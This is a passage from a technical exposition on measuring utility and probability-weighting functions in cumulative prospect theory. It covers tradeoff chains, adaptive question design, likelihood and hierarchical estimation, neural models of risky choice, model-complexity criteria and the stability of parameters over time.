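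In a second experiment, 42 people considered investments that depended on an election. The probability-equivalent answers were again too high, but the certainty-equivalent answers did not differ significantly from the tradeoff ones. The second result fits the theory a little poorly, because the theory predicts a larger gap. For the simulated person, the amount with utility halfway between those of $100 and $384 is 48% of the way from $100 to $384, and the certainty-equivalent method would put it at 40%. The subjects' averages were 47.5% with the tradeoff method and 46% with the certainty-equivalent method. With years of life the gap was close to what the 1992 parameters imply (46% against 39%), but with money it almost vanished. The tradeoff questions always came first, because their answers supplied the amounts for the other questions, so order may explain part of the differences.

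Across the experiments, subjects were more cautious about years of life than about money, but the tradeoff method gave similar utility curvature for both. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the extra caution came from larger departures from expected utility, such as the special appeal of certainty. An analyst assuming expected utility would have attributed it to a more curved utility function.

### From utility to w

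Once the experimenter has equally spaced amounts, w needs only one more type of question. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, measured utility first and then used it to find the weights, without choosing a formula for either function. In the second stage, the experimenter offers a sure $167 against a gamble that pays $384 with probability p and $100 otherwise, and looks for the p that makes them equally good. At that point

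$$u(167) = w(p)\,u(384) + (1-w(p))\,u(100).$$

With the utilities from the chain, this is 1/4 = w(p) × 1 + (1 − w(p)) × 0, so w(p) = 1/4. The simulated person is indifferent at p = 18%. Replacing the sure amount with $237 and then $309 gives probabilities of 65% and 93%, which have weights of 1/2 and 3/4.

The number of steps in the chain limits how small a weight this method can measure. With four steps, the smallest is 1/4. Someone with the 1992 parameters gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055, so measuring that weight would take about 18 steps, or some guesswork about utility between two points of the chain.

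Another concern is that the person answers in money in the first stage and in probabilities in the second, and people tend to pay more attention to whichever feature they answer in. Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis* (2000), report that Abdellaoui tried to limit this effect by inferring indifference from choices that he did not present in sequence. Bleichrodt and Pinto avoided it by asking for outcomes in both stages.

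Their subjects were 51 economics students in Barcelona, who answered questions about years of life in two interviews two weeks apart. The first stage produced six equal steps in utility, x₁ to x₆, starting from immediate death. In the second stage, for low and middling probabilities, the student compared a chance p of x₄, otherwise x₃, with a chance p of x₅, otherwise z, and said what z made them equal. This means that

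$$w(p)\,[u(x_5)-u(x_4)] = (1-w(p))\,[u(x_3)-u(z)].$$

If the answer is z = x₂, the two brackets are equal and w(p) = 1/2. If the utility of z is halfway between those of x₂ and x₃, w(p) = 1/3. A similar question covers high probabilities.

Gonzalez and Wu (1999) used a third method, alternating least squares, to estimate both functions from the same data about money. It holds one function fixed while adjusting the other to fit the answers, then swaps them, and repeats until neither changes. It doesn't need a formula for u or w, but it lacks the exact cancellation of the tradeoff method.

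To compare results, it helps to have a formula with two parameters:

$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

Here γ mainly controls how curved the function is and δ how high it lies. For gains, Bleichrodt and Pinto list δ = 0.65 and γ = 0.60 for Abdellaoui's data, and δ = 0.77 and γ = 0.44 for Gonzalez and Wu's. The table shows the weights these values give, next to those from the 1992 formula and the median weights of the Barcelona students.

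| Probability | 1992 formula, money | Abdellaoui, money | Gonzalez and Wu, money | Bleichrodt and Pinto, years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The results agree well, considering how different the methods are. All four columns show overweighting of a 10% chance and underweighting of a 90% chance, so the inverse-S shape in the 1992 paper did not come only from the formula that paper used.

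Individuals vary more than the table shows. Of the 49 students whom Bleichrodt and Pinto analysed, 29 had utility that flattened over most of the range, 13 had mostly linear utility, and one had utility that mostly steepened. More than 80% had a distortion function that was steep near both 0 and 1, a few had one that curved the same way throughout, and none had a linear one. Two-parameter formulas fitted individuals better than one-parameter formulas, reducing the average squared error by between 11% and 34%, but improved the fit to the group averages only slightly. Gonzalez and Wu found the same. People differ in the overall height of w, and averaging hides this. An agent with a one-parameter w may imitate a particular user badly even when it imitates the average person fairly well.

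The term "parameter-free" also needs a small qualification, because the students' answers in the second stage usually fell between two points of the chain. Bleichrodt and Pinto had to estimate the utilities there, which they did once with straight lines and once with a power function. With straight lines, slightly more students overweighted a 10% chance of gaining years than overweighted a 10% chance of missing out on them. With the power function, three times as many leaned the other way. The inverse-S shape appears with both methods, but the result of this finer comparison depends on which one is used.

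### Losses and loss aversion

The tradeoff method works the same way for losses as for gains, except that the chain and gauge outcomes are losses and w⁻ cancels instead of w⁺. Abdellaoui found that utility was concave for gains and convex for losses, as Tversky and Kahneman had assumed. Bleichrodt and Pinto list his results in terms of Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, with a parameter for w of 0.60 for gains and 0.70 for losses, almost the same as in the 1992 study.

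Two separate chains don't reveal loss aversion, since nothing connects their units. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, extended the tradeoff method to chains that run through losses, the reference point and gains. The simulated person can illustrate the idea. The three linked questions in the previous section established that a gain of $37 and a loss of $15 have utilities of equal size. Two further questions extend the gains:

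1. What loss makes an even chance of winning $37 or losing that amount just acceptable? About $14.
2. What gain x makes an even chance of winning x or losing $14 as good as an even chance of $37 or nothing? About $82.

In the first answer, the weighted disutility of losing $14 equals the weighted utility of winning $37. In the second, replacing $37 with x offsets the same loss. The weights cancel, so x, here $82, has twice the utility of $37. A third step gives $130. The same procedure for losses gives $33 and $52. The experimenter can then match gains of $37, $82 and $130 with equally painful losses of $15, $33 and $52, respectively, without assuming a formula for u.

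This only works if the experimenter knows where the reference point is. It is plausibly zero for money but less obvious for years of life. Bleichrodt and Pinto found higher weights than most studies of money and suggested that the students may have seen every outcome as a loss, because each was shorter than a normal life expectancy. If so, the students' utility for losses was concave, the opposite of what Abdellaoui found for money.

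### Errors, incentives and the number of questions

The most obvious weakness of a chain is that each answer becomes part of the next question. Suppose the simulated person carelessly answers $180 instead of $167 and makes no further mistakes. The chain becomes $100, $180, $251, $324 and $399. The later steps are still equal in utility, so the error doesn't grow, but the first step is too large, and $180 has a utility of 0.285 instead of 0.25. In the second stage, the person finds a sure $180 as good as a gamble that pays $399 with a 24% chance and $100 otherwise. The experimenter concludes that a 24% chance has a weight of 0.25 and that this person barely distorts it. The correct weight is 0.285, so the $13 error hides most of the distortion at that probability.

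Wakker and Deneffe estimate that if the errors at each step are independent and equal in size, the ninth value has three times the error of the first. As a remedy, they suggest measuring the chain again with different gauge amounts. For example, the experimenter can replace the $10 gauge with $20 and ask what should replace $50 to keep $167 as the right answer. The simulated person says $62. With gauges of $20 and $62, the remaining answers should again be $237, $309 and $384. If they aren't, the experimenter can ask the person to reconsider.

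Bleichrodt and Pinto instead simulated how errors propagate. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 5% to the answers, or to the utility differences behind them, and repeated this a thousand times. The resulting errors in the weights never exceeded 5% of the weight, and they concluded that error propagation was not a problem. However, these are errors in the aggregate weights. If the aggregate averages 49 students with independent errors, a single student's error would be about seven times as large, or roughly 0.08 for the weight of a 10% chance. The aggregate weights are accurate enough to describe students as a group, but an error of that size is too large for setting the parameters of one person's agent.

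Noise can also make it look as if people distort probabilities when they don't. *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (Wilcox, 2016) showed that people who follow expected utility, but whose utility function varies from one occasion to the next, can have average certainty equivalents that look just like inverse-S distortion. As an extreme example, suppose someone's utility is the square root of money half the time and its square the other half. A 5% chance of $100 is then worth either $0.25 or $22.36, for an average of about $11.30, more than twice the expected value of $5. A 90% chance is worth about $87.90 on average, less than the expected value of $90. This person appears to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, despite never distorting any. Average certainty equivalents are therefore weak evidence of distortion unless the experimenter also models the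 noise.

Chains also give people who understand the procedure an **incentive** to exaggerate if the experimenter pays out one randomly chosen gamble for real. Answering $300 instead of $167 puts an even chance of $300 or $50 in the next question and improves all later gambles too. The experimenter can make the chain hard to notice by inferring each amount from simple choices mixed with unrelated ones. Another option is to pay only for questions whose amounts don't depend on earlier answers, but then the answers in the chain are hypothetical.

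Bleichrodt and Pinto could not pay the students in years of life, so they gave them a flat fee of about $30, which removes any reason to exaggerate but also any financial reason to think hard. To justify this, they cite a review by Camerer and Hogarth (1999), which concluded that incentives help most in tasks unlike theirs. People can take shortcuts with or without incentives. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 16 of 81 subjects kept the difference between successive answers constant, a pattern that linear utility would also produce.

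The third drawback is the number of questions. A chain needs one more answer than the certainty-equivalent method for the same number of utilities, because it doesn't take the probability weight as given. People find it easier to choose between options than to name an amount, but choosing takes more questions. Narrowing an amount down to one of 32 values takes five choices if the experimenter halves the range each time. At that rate, measuring the simulated person's four utility steps and three weights takes 35 choices. Those choices cover only gains and include no repeats to measure noise.

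### Letting the answers choose the next question

Halving the range is a simple adaptive design in which each answer determines the next question, and five choices give the same precision as a list of 31. A more general version keeps a probability for every candidate pair of functions, updates these probabilities after each answer, and selects the next question that is expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

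Let P(f) be the current probability of candidate f, and let p_f(q) be the chance that someone with those functions picks the first option in question q. The expected information from q is

$$I(q) = H\Big(\sum_f P(f)\,p_f(q)\Big) - \sum_f P(f)\,H\big(p_f(q)\big),$$

where H(p) = −p log₂p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The first term is how uncertain the answer is now. The second is how uncertain it would still be if the experimenter knew the functions, because people choose noisily. A good question is one where the candidates confidently predict different answers.

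Suppose the two candidates are the original 1992 functions and their squared versions from the previous section, and that they are equally likely. Offering a 50% chance of $100 against a sure $37 gives no information, because both candidates predict that the person will choose the gamble half the time. The answer is as uncertain as possible, but only because the person's choices are noisy. Offering an even chance of $100 or $25 against a sure $50 is much more informative. If the original functions predict that the person will choose the gamble 80% of the time and the squared ones predict 20%, each answer gives an average of 0.28 bits of information, and the experimenter needs about five answers on average to be 95% sure which candidate is right. If the predictions are 60% and 40%, each answer gives an average of 0.03 bits, and reaching the same confidence takes about 37 answers.

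Those savings assume that one of the candidates is correct and that the answers are independent, but real people get tired and remember their earlier answers. This approach still handles mistakes better than a chain does. A careless answer shifts the probabilities in the wrong direction, but later answers can shift them back, whereas a chain treats each answer as exact and builds on it.

Reinforcement learning has begun to use similar methods. Dispoto, Restelli and Ventre (2026), in *Eliciting ESG Preferences for Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Optimization*, trained one policy that can manage a portfolio under many different trade-offs between financial performance and ratings for environmental, social and governance standards. A manager then compares pairs of portfolios, and an algorithm picks each new pair based on the earlier answers. The algorithm models utility with a Gaussian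 process, which allows almost any smooth shape. In the experiments, language models were prompted to act as the managers, so the results can't show how many questions the method would save a human. The method's goal is also more modest than measuring u and w. Dispoto and colleagues describe the trade-off setting it selects as a way to get a portfolio the manager likes, not as an identifiable set of the manager's utility coefficients.

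Adaptive designs are also more vulnerable to a wrong formula than the tradeoff method. If every candidate for w has Prelec's one-parameter form, the algorithm will choose questions mainly to pin down η, not to check whether w crosses the diagonal at 0.37. If someone's w crosses elsewhere, the estimate will be precise but wrong, and the answers may contain little evidence of the mistake. Including more flexible candidates helps but requires more questions. It also helps to reserve some questions for a fixed set that the algorithm cannot change.

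## Fitting the functions to records of choices

Tradeoff chains and adaptive designs both require an experimenter who can decide what to ask next. Often, though, a researcher has only a record of which gambles people saw and which ones they picked. The researcher then usually estimates all the parameters at once, by searching for the pair of utility and probability-distortion functions that makes the recorded choices most probable.

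### The likelihood of a record

Suppose question i offers prospects Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person picked Aᵢ and 0 otherwise. Let φ stand for all the parameters of u and w, and let Pᵢ be the probability of picking Aᵢ under the logistic choice rule, given the CPT values that φ implies and the consistency factor θ. The log-likelihood of the whole record is

$$\ell(\varphi,\theta) = \sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln P_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-P_i)\,\big].$$

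Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the φ and θ that maximize ℓ. A computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters in a direction that raises ℓ, usually from several starting points because the search can get stuck at a local maximum.

Someone might prefer a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $8, but prefer a sure $80 to a 95% chance of $100. With the 1992 parameters and θ = 0.25, these answers have probabilities of 0.58 and 0.60, so the likelihood of the pair is 0.35. In both questions the rejected option has the higher expected value, so a model based only on expected value gives each answer a probability of at most 0.5, whatever θ is, and the pair a likelihood of at most 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 1.4 is weak evidence for the 1992 parameters. But if the same pattern appeared in 25 such pairs of answers, those parameters would make the record more than 4,000 times as likely as the best expected-value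 model would.

The fitted functions depend on the assumed formulas, as Stott showed by comparing 256 variants. An error in one function also causes an error in the other. If an analyst assumes linear utility for a person who has the 1992 functions, the certainty equivalents of 5%, 50% and 95% chances of $100 will imply weights of 0.10, 0.37 and 0.77. The true weights are 0.13, 0.42 and 0.79. The fitted w is too low at every probability between 0 and 1 because the analyst has attributed the effect of u's curvature to w.

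The choice rule is an assumption too, and a single θ for all questions is probably wrong. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) gives an example with three options: a 25% chance of $27, otherwise $3; a sure $9; and a 20% chance of $20, otherwise $3.20. The first two each have an expected value of $9, which is $2.44 more than the third, so the logistic rule predicts that someone who goes by expected value will choose each of them over the third equally consistently. Yet it is much easier to see that the first gamble beats the third, because it has a bigger top prize and a better chance of winning it. Comparing the third with the sure $9 means trading a higher prize against a low probability. Shubatt and Yang therefore divide the difference in value by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. In their data, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict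 themselves on a repeated question when the tradeoff was hardest than when it was easiest. A model with one θ can't represent this, so the fit may distort u or w to compensate.

### Recovering known parameters

A fitting program returns parameter estimates even when they are wrong, so researchers test it on simulated data. They choose parameters, simulate noisy answers from them, fit the model to those answers, and check whether the estimates are close to the original parameters.

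Even under ideal conditions, the estimates are fairly imprecise. A simulated person with the 1992 parameters for gains and θ = 0.25 would pick a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $30 about three times in four. This person makes 60 choices, 20 each for a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of $100, always against a sure amount at the exact point of indifference. If the researcher already knows θ and the correct formulas, the usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of about 0.07 for α and 0.04 for γ. A 95% interval for α then runs from about 0.75 to 1.01, which includes α = 1, or linear utility. Halving the standard errors would take 240 choices. More would be needed if the questions were badly placed, because one that the person answers the same way 98% of the time provides roughly a tenth as much information as one at the point of indifference, or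 less.

Different parameters can also explain the same choices. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, found that without certain constraints on the parameters, CPT can produce loss aversion without λ. For example, if λ is 1, the exponent for gains is 0.70 and the exponent for losses is 0.88, a loss of $50 outweighs an equal gain by a factor of 2.0, a loss of $100 by 2.3 and a loss of $200 by 2.6. If the stakes in a record stay within that range, a fitting program can attribute the same caution to λ or to the difference between the exponents. Forcing the exponents to be equal removes this ambiguity, but assumes that the utility function curves equally for gains and losses.

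Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, criticise a popular source of such records, in which people accept or reject even-chance gambles with one gain and one loss. In these gambles, different combinations of λ and the curvature of u can lead to the same choices. For example, if two people have the same probability weights, one with the 1992 parameters and one with linear utility and λ = 2.54 both accept when the gain is more than 2.74 times the loss.

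These problems depend on the questions asked as well as on the model. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* proposes measuring, for each experimental design, how much the predicted choices change with each parameter. Applied to CPT, the method shows that some parameter values are easier to recover than others, and that how hard one parameter is to recover depends on the values of the others. A researcher can run this check before recruiting participants.

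### Pooling information across people

Most people will not answer 240 questions, so hierarchical estimation supplements each person's answers with other people's. It treats each person's parameters as draws from a population distribution, for example a normal distribution of α with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and estimates the individual and population parameters together. The Bayesian version also starts with a prior over μ and τ, and returns a full distribution for each parameter instead of a single best value.

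When everything is roughly normal, the effect on one person is a weighted average:

$$\hat\alpha_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,\hat\alpha_{\text{own}} + \frac{s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,\mu,$$

where s is the standard error of the estimate from that person's answers alone. With 12 choices of the ideal kind described above, s is about 0.15. If μ is 0.88 and τ is also 0.15, someone whose own answers suggest α = 0.60 gets a pooled estimate of 0.74, halfway to the population mean. With 60 choices the pooled estimate would be about 0.65, since the person's own answers now count for more.

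On average, this tradeoff reduces error. In the 12-choice case, the typical error falls from 0.15 to about 0.11. Nilsson and colleagues reported advantages over fitting each person separately, using both simulated and real data, and *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* found significantly more reliable individual estimates than with other common methods. But more accurate parameters don't guarantee better predictions. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation* compared pooled and separate estimates for people who made risky choices on two occasions. It measured how stable their parameters were and how well the fitted model predicted their choices, and found that which method did better depended on the measure.

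The method improves estimates on average, but it also biases those for unusual people towards the typical value. If someone's α is 0.60, the 12-choice estimate will be too high by 0.14 on average, because the method attributes part of the person's difference from the typical person to chance. The assumed distribution of α in the population can also cause errors. If half the people have α = 0.6 and the other half have α = 1, a model with a single normal distribution pulls everyone's estimate towards 0.8, although nobody has that α. An agent built for one user inherits these errors, and it misrepresents users with uncommon attitudes the most.

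Pooling can't supply information that the questions never elicited. If everyone in the sample chose only among single-prize gambles, u and w would stay confounded for all of them, and only the priors would separate the two. But when the questions are good, pooling makes it practical to estimate richer models. Fraser's *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* uses separate noise levels for gains, losses and mixed prospects, and a utility formula that allows for risk-seeking in low-stakes mixed prospects.

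### Learning the shapes of u and w

With enough data, a researcher can fit u and w without assuming a formula for either. The fitting method then has to ensure that w increases from 0 to 1, and that u is increasing and equals zero at the reference point.

A monotone spline is a smooth curve made by adding up simple building blocks. For w, each block Iₖ is a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1 over part of the probability range, and

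$$w(p)=\sum_k a_k I_k(p), \qquad a_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k a_k = 1.$$

The function w never falls, because no block falls and no coefficient is negative, and it ends at 1 because the coefficients add up to 1. If the blocks are straight ramps, each coefficient is the rise in w over its interval. For example, w approximates the 1992 function if it rises by 0.19 between 0 and 10%, 0.10 between 10% and 25%, 0.13 between 25% and 50%, 0.15 between 50% and 75%, 0.14 between 75% and 90%, and 0.29 between 90% and 100%. The researcher only has to estimate these six rises.

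A neural network, which builds a curve by passing its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, needs similar treatment. If all its weights are non-negative and its nonlinear functions never decrease, its output g can't decrease. Rescaling then fixes the ends:

$$w(p)=\frac{g(p)-g(0)}{g(1)-g(0)}.$$

For utility, it is enough to set u(x) = g(x) − g(0) and choose a convention for the unit. A smooth network rounds off a kink at zero, so a researcher who wants to measure loss aversion should use separate networks for gains and losses.

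Fitting works as before. For each choice, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to any parameter is θ(yᵢ − Pᵢ) times the derivative of the difference in value between the two options. If the model gave a 70% probability to an option that the person rejected, the update lowers that option's value relative to the alternative. Sorting the outcomes does not complicate the derivative, because the ranks are known from the prospects and the weights are differences between values of w.

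Learned curves are no better than formulas at probabilities that the recorded choices don't cover, because the values of w there depend on the building blocks or on how the network happens to interpolate.

### Ten thousand choice problems

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested learned functions on the largest experiment on risky choice at that time. Earlier datasets were too small for the purpose. The largest, from *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky and colleagues, 2019), had fewer than 300 choice problems, and influential papers had used a few dozen. Peterson and colleagues collected choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 problems and paid each participant according to one randomly selected choice. (The public version, Peterson,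 Bourgin and colleagues' *choices13k Dataset*, has 13,006 problems.)

Each model predicted the proportion of people who would choose gamble A over gamble B. Peterson and colleagues trained the models on about 9,000 problems, tested them on about 1,000 others, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their main measure was the mean squared error of the predicted proportions. They also reported accuracy, the share of problems in which the model predicted the majority's choice.

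The first model used expected utility, with a neural network to learn u and the logistic choice rule. The second added a network that distorts the probabilities. Each later model dropped one more assumption of the theory, and the last was a network that takes in all the numbers in both gambles and can combine them in any way.

| Model | What the networks learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | One utility function | 81.41% |
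| Neural prospect theory | One utility function and one distortion function | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, and how to mix them for a given problem | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent network | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

Learning the shapes of the functions improved predictions modestly. The learned utility function predicted new problems better than every classic formula, using only a quarter of the data. The learned utility and distortion functions together beat every classic version of prospect theory with a fifth of the data. The learned curves still have familiar shapes. Utility flattens out as amounts grow and is asymmetric between gains and losses, and people overweight low and medium probabilities, though much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute part of that difference to their wider range of problems. Adding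 a distortion function to learned utility corrected the predicted majority choice for about nine more problems in a thousand, and moving from that model to the context-dependent network corrected another 25.

With only as much data as earlier studies had, however, models designed by researchers predicted better than the learned ones. A single user will never answer thousands of questions, so the learned shapes are useful mainly for describing a population, and that description can then be the starting point for fitting an individual. Peterson and colleagues similarly trained their mixture model on everyone, then adjusted it to each participant. Its average squared error on that person's other decisions was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best classic prospect theory formulas fitted the same way.

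The distortion function in neural prospect theory is not the w that a CPT agent needs, because it distorts each outcome's probability separately, as the 1979 theory did. Peterson and colleagues also fitted a cumulative version, with different distortion functions for gains and losses. It predicted better than the non-cumulative version when data were scarce but slightly worse with the full dataset. They point out that only the non-cumulative version can violate dominance, the flaw that led to the cumulative rule.

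The largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that a gamble's value doesn't depend on the other gamble. A network that valued each gamble separately, but didn't have to multiply utilities by weights, improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. Giving the network both gambles at once helped even more. Peterson and colleagues then returned to multiplying utilities by weights and added one kind of context at a time. Letting utilities depend on the other outcomes in the same gamble made little difference. Letting them depend on the outcomes of both gambles helped a lot, and letting the weights depend on both sets of probabilities added only a little more.

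The mixture of theories is a compact version of this idea. It contains two utility functions, two distortion functions, and two networks that set the weight on each function in a given problem. When one gamble dominates the other, the model instead predicts a fixed probability of choosing the dominated one. After training, one utility function was symmetric and the other loss-averse, and one distortion function was linear while the other overweighted low probabilities. The parts therefore resemble expected utility and prospect theory, but which part applies depends on the alternatives, and no single pair (u, w) can reproduce that dependence.

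### Theory as a substitute for data

Flexible models can predict well without large datasets. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a prediction competition in which fairly generic machine-learning models beat psychological theories, even though the competition provided only 210 pairs of gambles for training. Other researchers have built psychological theory into the training process.

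Bourgin and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, train a network first on artificial choices generated by a psychological model and then on human ones. The psychological model is BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which combines a gamble's expected value with the results of four kinds of mental simulation. The network learns a reasonable theory of choice from the artificial data, and training on human choices then only has to correct it. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, applied this method to a laboratory dataset with 150 problems. Networks trained without the artificial choices memorised the training problems and failed on new ones. When the artificial choices were included, the mean squared error on held-out problems was 0.0053, against 0.0098 for BEAST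 alone, which means the predicted proportions were typically off by 7 percentage points instead of 10.

Another option is to give a standard learning algorithm quantities that psychologists think people attend to, such as which gamble is more likely to pay more. Plonsky and others had worked out a list of these. Thomas and colleagues trained models on the large online dataset and tested them on the laboratory one. An algorithm with these extra inputs had an error of 0.0144. The network that had first learned from BEAST had an error of 0.0138, compared with 0.0194 for the same network without that step. This test slightly favors the network that learned from BEAST, because the artificial choices it learned from imitated the laboratory data.

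All of these errors are far above 0.0053, so something other than the models differs between the datasets. Thomas and colleagues traced much of the difference to careless answers. When one gamble dominated the other, the share of laboratory subjects who picked the better one was nearly always between 84% and 100%. Online, it ranged from 62% to 97%. They then added noise to the network trained on laboratory data, assuming that 27.6% of online participants guess at random and that the rest choose less consistently, with log-odds multiplied by 0.62. Under these assumptions, if 95% of laboratory subjects would choose an option, only 76% of online participants would. Adding these two parameters reduced the network's error on the online test problems from 0.0277 to 0.0153, closing more than half of the gap to networks trained on online data.

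That result complicates the finding about cumulative and separate distortion. One gamble dominates the other in 16% of the problems in the public dataset, and people who guess will pick the worse one half the time. The model that can violate dominance may owe some of its advantage to fitting these guesses. A likelihood for online data should therefore include a guessing rate. Without one, the guesses will lower the fitted θ or change the shape of w, and an agent that uses the result will imitate people's inattention as if it were a preference.

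### Measuring how flexible a specification is

A flexible model can score best in a comparison by fitting noise. The usual safeguards are to penalise each parameter, as AIC and BIC do, or to test the model's predictions on answers held back from fitting (cross-validation). *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) shows that both safeguards can fail for models of risky choice.

His method, minimum description length, measures flexibility directly. Take every dataset that an experiment could produce, find the highest likelihood the model can give to each, and add these up. The logarithm of the sum is the model's complexity:

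$$\text{COMP} = \ln \sum_{\text{datasets } d} \max_{\varphi} P_\varphi(d).$$

For continuous answers, the sum becomes an integral. A model that can fit almost anything has a large sum. The researcher prefers the model with the smallest value of COMP minus the model's maximised log-likelihood on the actual data.

Cueva compared two models with two parameters each: expected utility with u(x) = (ω + x)^α, and linear utility with Prelec's two-parameter distortion function. He simulated certainty equivalents for 50 gambles, 10,000 times for each model. When expected utility had generated the answers, AIC and BIC selected it only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Cross-validation selected it 68% of the time, and minimum description length 99%. The distortion function's parameters separately control its curvature and height, so this model can fit a wide range of answers. The utility function's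 parameters both affect its concavity, so their effects partly overlap. The complexity is 5.12 for the distortion model and 1.88 for expected utility, so the distortion model has to make the data about 26 times as likely as expected utility does before minimum description length selects it.

Flexibility also depends on the questions. In another simulation, each model had one free parameter, either the exponent α or Prelec's η.

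| Questions | Complexity of the utility model | Complexity of the distortion model |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range of payoffs and probabilities | 2.50 | 2.18 |
| Payoffs close together | 0.19 | 2.18 |
| Probabilities between 32% and 42% | 1.97 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the probabilities lie near the fixed crossing point of Prelec's function, so changing η hardly changes any answer. Cross-validation then identified the distortion model only 49% of the time when it was true. With closely spaced payoffs, it identified the utility model 56% of the time. In both cases, the answers determine the true model's parameter so poorly that the model's predictions vary with the noise, and a wrong but more stable model can predict the held-out answers better. Cueva's method was right at least 94% of the time with all three sets of questions. The complexity doesn't depend on the answers, so a researcher can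 calculate it in advance. A value near zero indicates that the questions will reveal little about that parameter.

On real data, the choice of criterion changes the conclusion. Cueva reanalysed answers from 179 people who had each given certainty equivalents for 25 gambles with gains and 25 with losses. No gamble mixed gains with losses, so none of the models included λ. Cross-validation selected the fullest version of prospect theory, with four parameters, for 78 people, and AIC selected it for 76. Minimum description length selected it for only 15, and selected linear utility with a one-parameter distortion function for 86. It selected the full model less often than AIC did because its penalty for extra parameters is larger. AIC selects the full model over the one-parameter model if it makes a person's answers more than about 20 times as likely, whereas Cueva's minimum description length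 criterion requires a factor of about 100,000.

Fifty noisy answers seldom justify describing curvature in u separately when a distortion function alone fits nearly as well, so the result does not show that half of these people have linear utility. Leaving out curvature is fine for summarising the experiment but less so for an agent, which may face much larger stakes, where curvature matters more. The penalties depend on the range of parameter values the researcher allows and on a minimum noise level, without which the complexity would be infinite.

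A related approach measures fit and flexibility separately. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in choices that a model captures, and restrictiveness is how badly the model fits artificial data. A good theory scores high on both. Shubatt and Yang report that their model, in which noise depends on the difficulty of the comparison, captures over 90% of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries and is more restrictive than the leading alternatives. Their noise model also improves the predictive power of leading models of lottery and intertemporal choice by 10% to 22%. Modeling the noise better may therefore help more in fitting u and w to a record of choices than adding a parameter to either function.

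## Whether people have stable functions to learn

The fitting methods described so far assume that a person has one utility function and one distortion function, and that neither changes while the researcher collects answers. But people's answers vary between occasions and between formats, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the answers vary randomly around fixed functions, the researcher only needs more data. If the functions shift with something observable, such as how the probabilities were presented, the researcher can fit separate functions for separate conditions. But if people don't use anything like u and w to reach their answers, the fitted curves summarise one dataset and may not predict the next.

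### The same people a week or a month later

*Measuring the time stability of Prospect Theory preferences* (Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer, 2012) measured the CPT parameters of 86 subjects twice, one month apart. The estimates were very stable for the group as a whole, but a third of the subjects, nearly thirty people, showed significant instability. With a conventional 5% error rate, we would expect only about four to do so by chance.

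The distribution of parameters across a population can stay stable while individuals' parameters change. *Temporal Stability of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Lau, Yoo and Zhao, 2023) uses a statistical model that distinguishes these two kinds of stability. If every subject swapped parameters with someone else between sessions, the distribution would stay the same. A researcher could still use it as the starting point for pooled estimation, but an agent built for one user in the first session would have the wrong functions by the second.

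Some of the apparent instability may come from how the parameters are measured. Zeisberger and colleagues point out that parameters can differ a lot and still imply very similar preferences. Suppose that between sessions both of someone's estimated functions are raised to the same power, so that α falls from 0.88 to 0.70 and the weight of a 50% chance rises from 0.42 to 0.50. Their single-prize choices stay the same, and their certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 or $25 rises only from $55 to $59. Comparing α across sessions would suggest that this person had changed, although their behaviour hardly had. Comparing the choices that the parameters predict is therefore a better test of stability.

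An experiment by Glöckner and Pachur allows such a test. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, describe and reanalyse it. In each of two sessions a week apart, 64 people answered 138 problems involving two-outcome lotteries, 38 of which appeared in both sessions. The outcomes ranged from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200, and each subject received a payment proportional to the outcome of one randomly chosen lottery. These are the median estimates from fitting each person separately, with the two-parameter distortion function in which γ controls curvature and δ height:

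| Parameter | First session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| α, for gains and losses | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| λ | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| γ for gains | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| δ for gains | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| γ for losses | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| δ for losses | 2.46 | 2.22 |
| θ | 0.46 | 0.44 |

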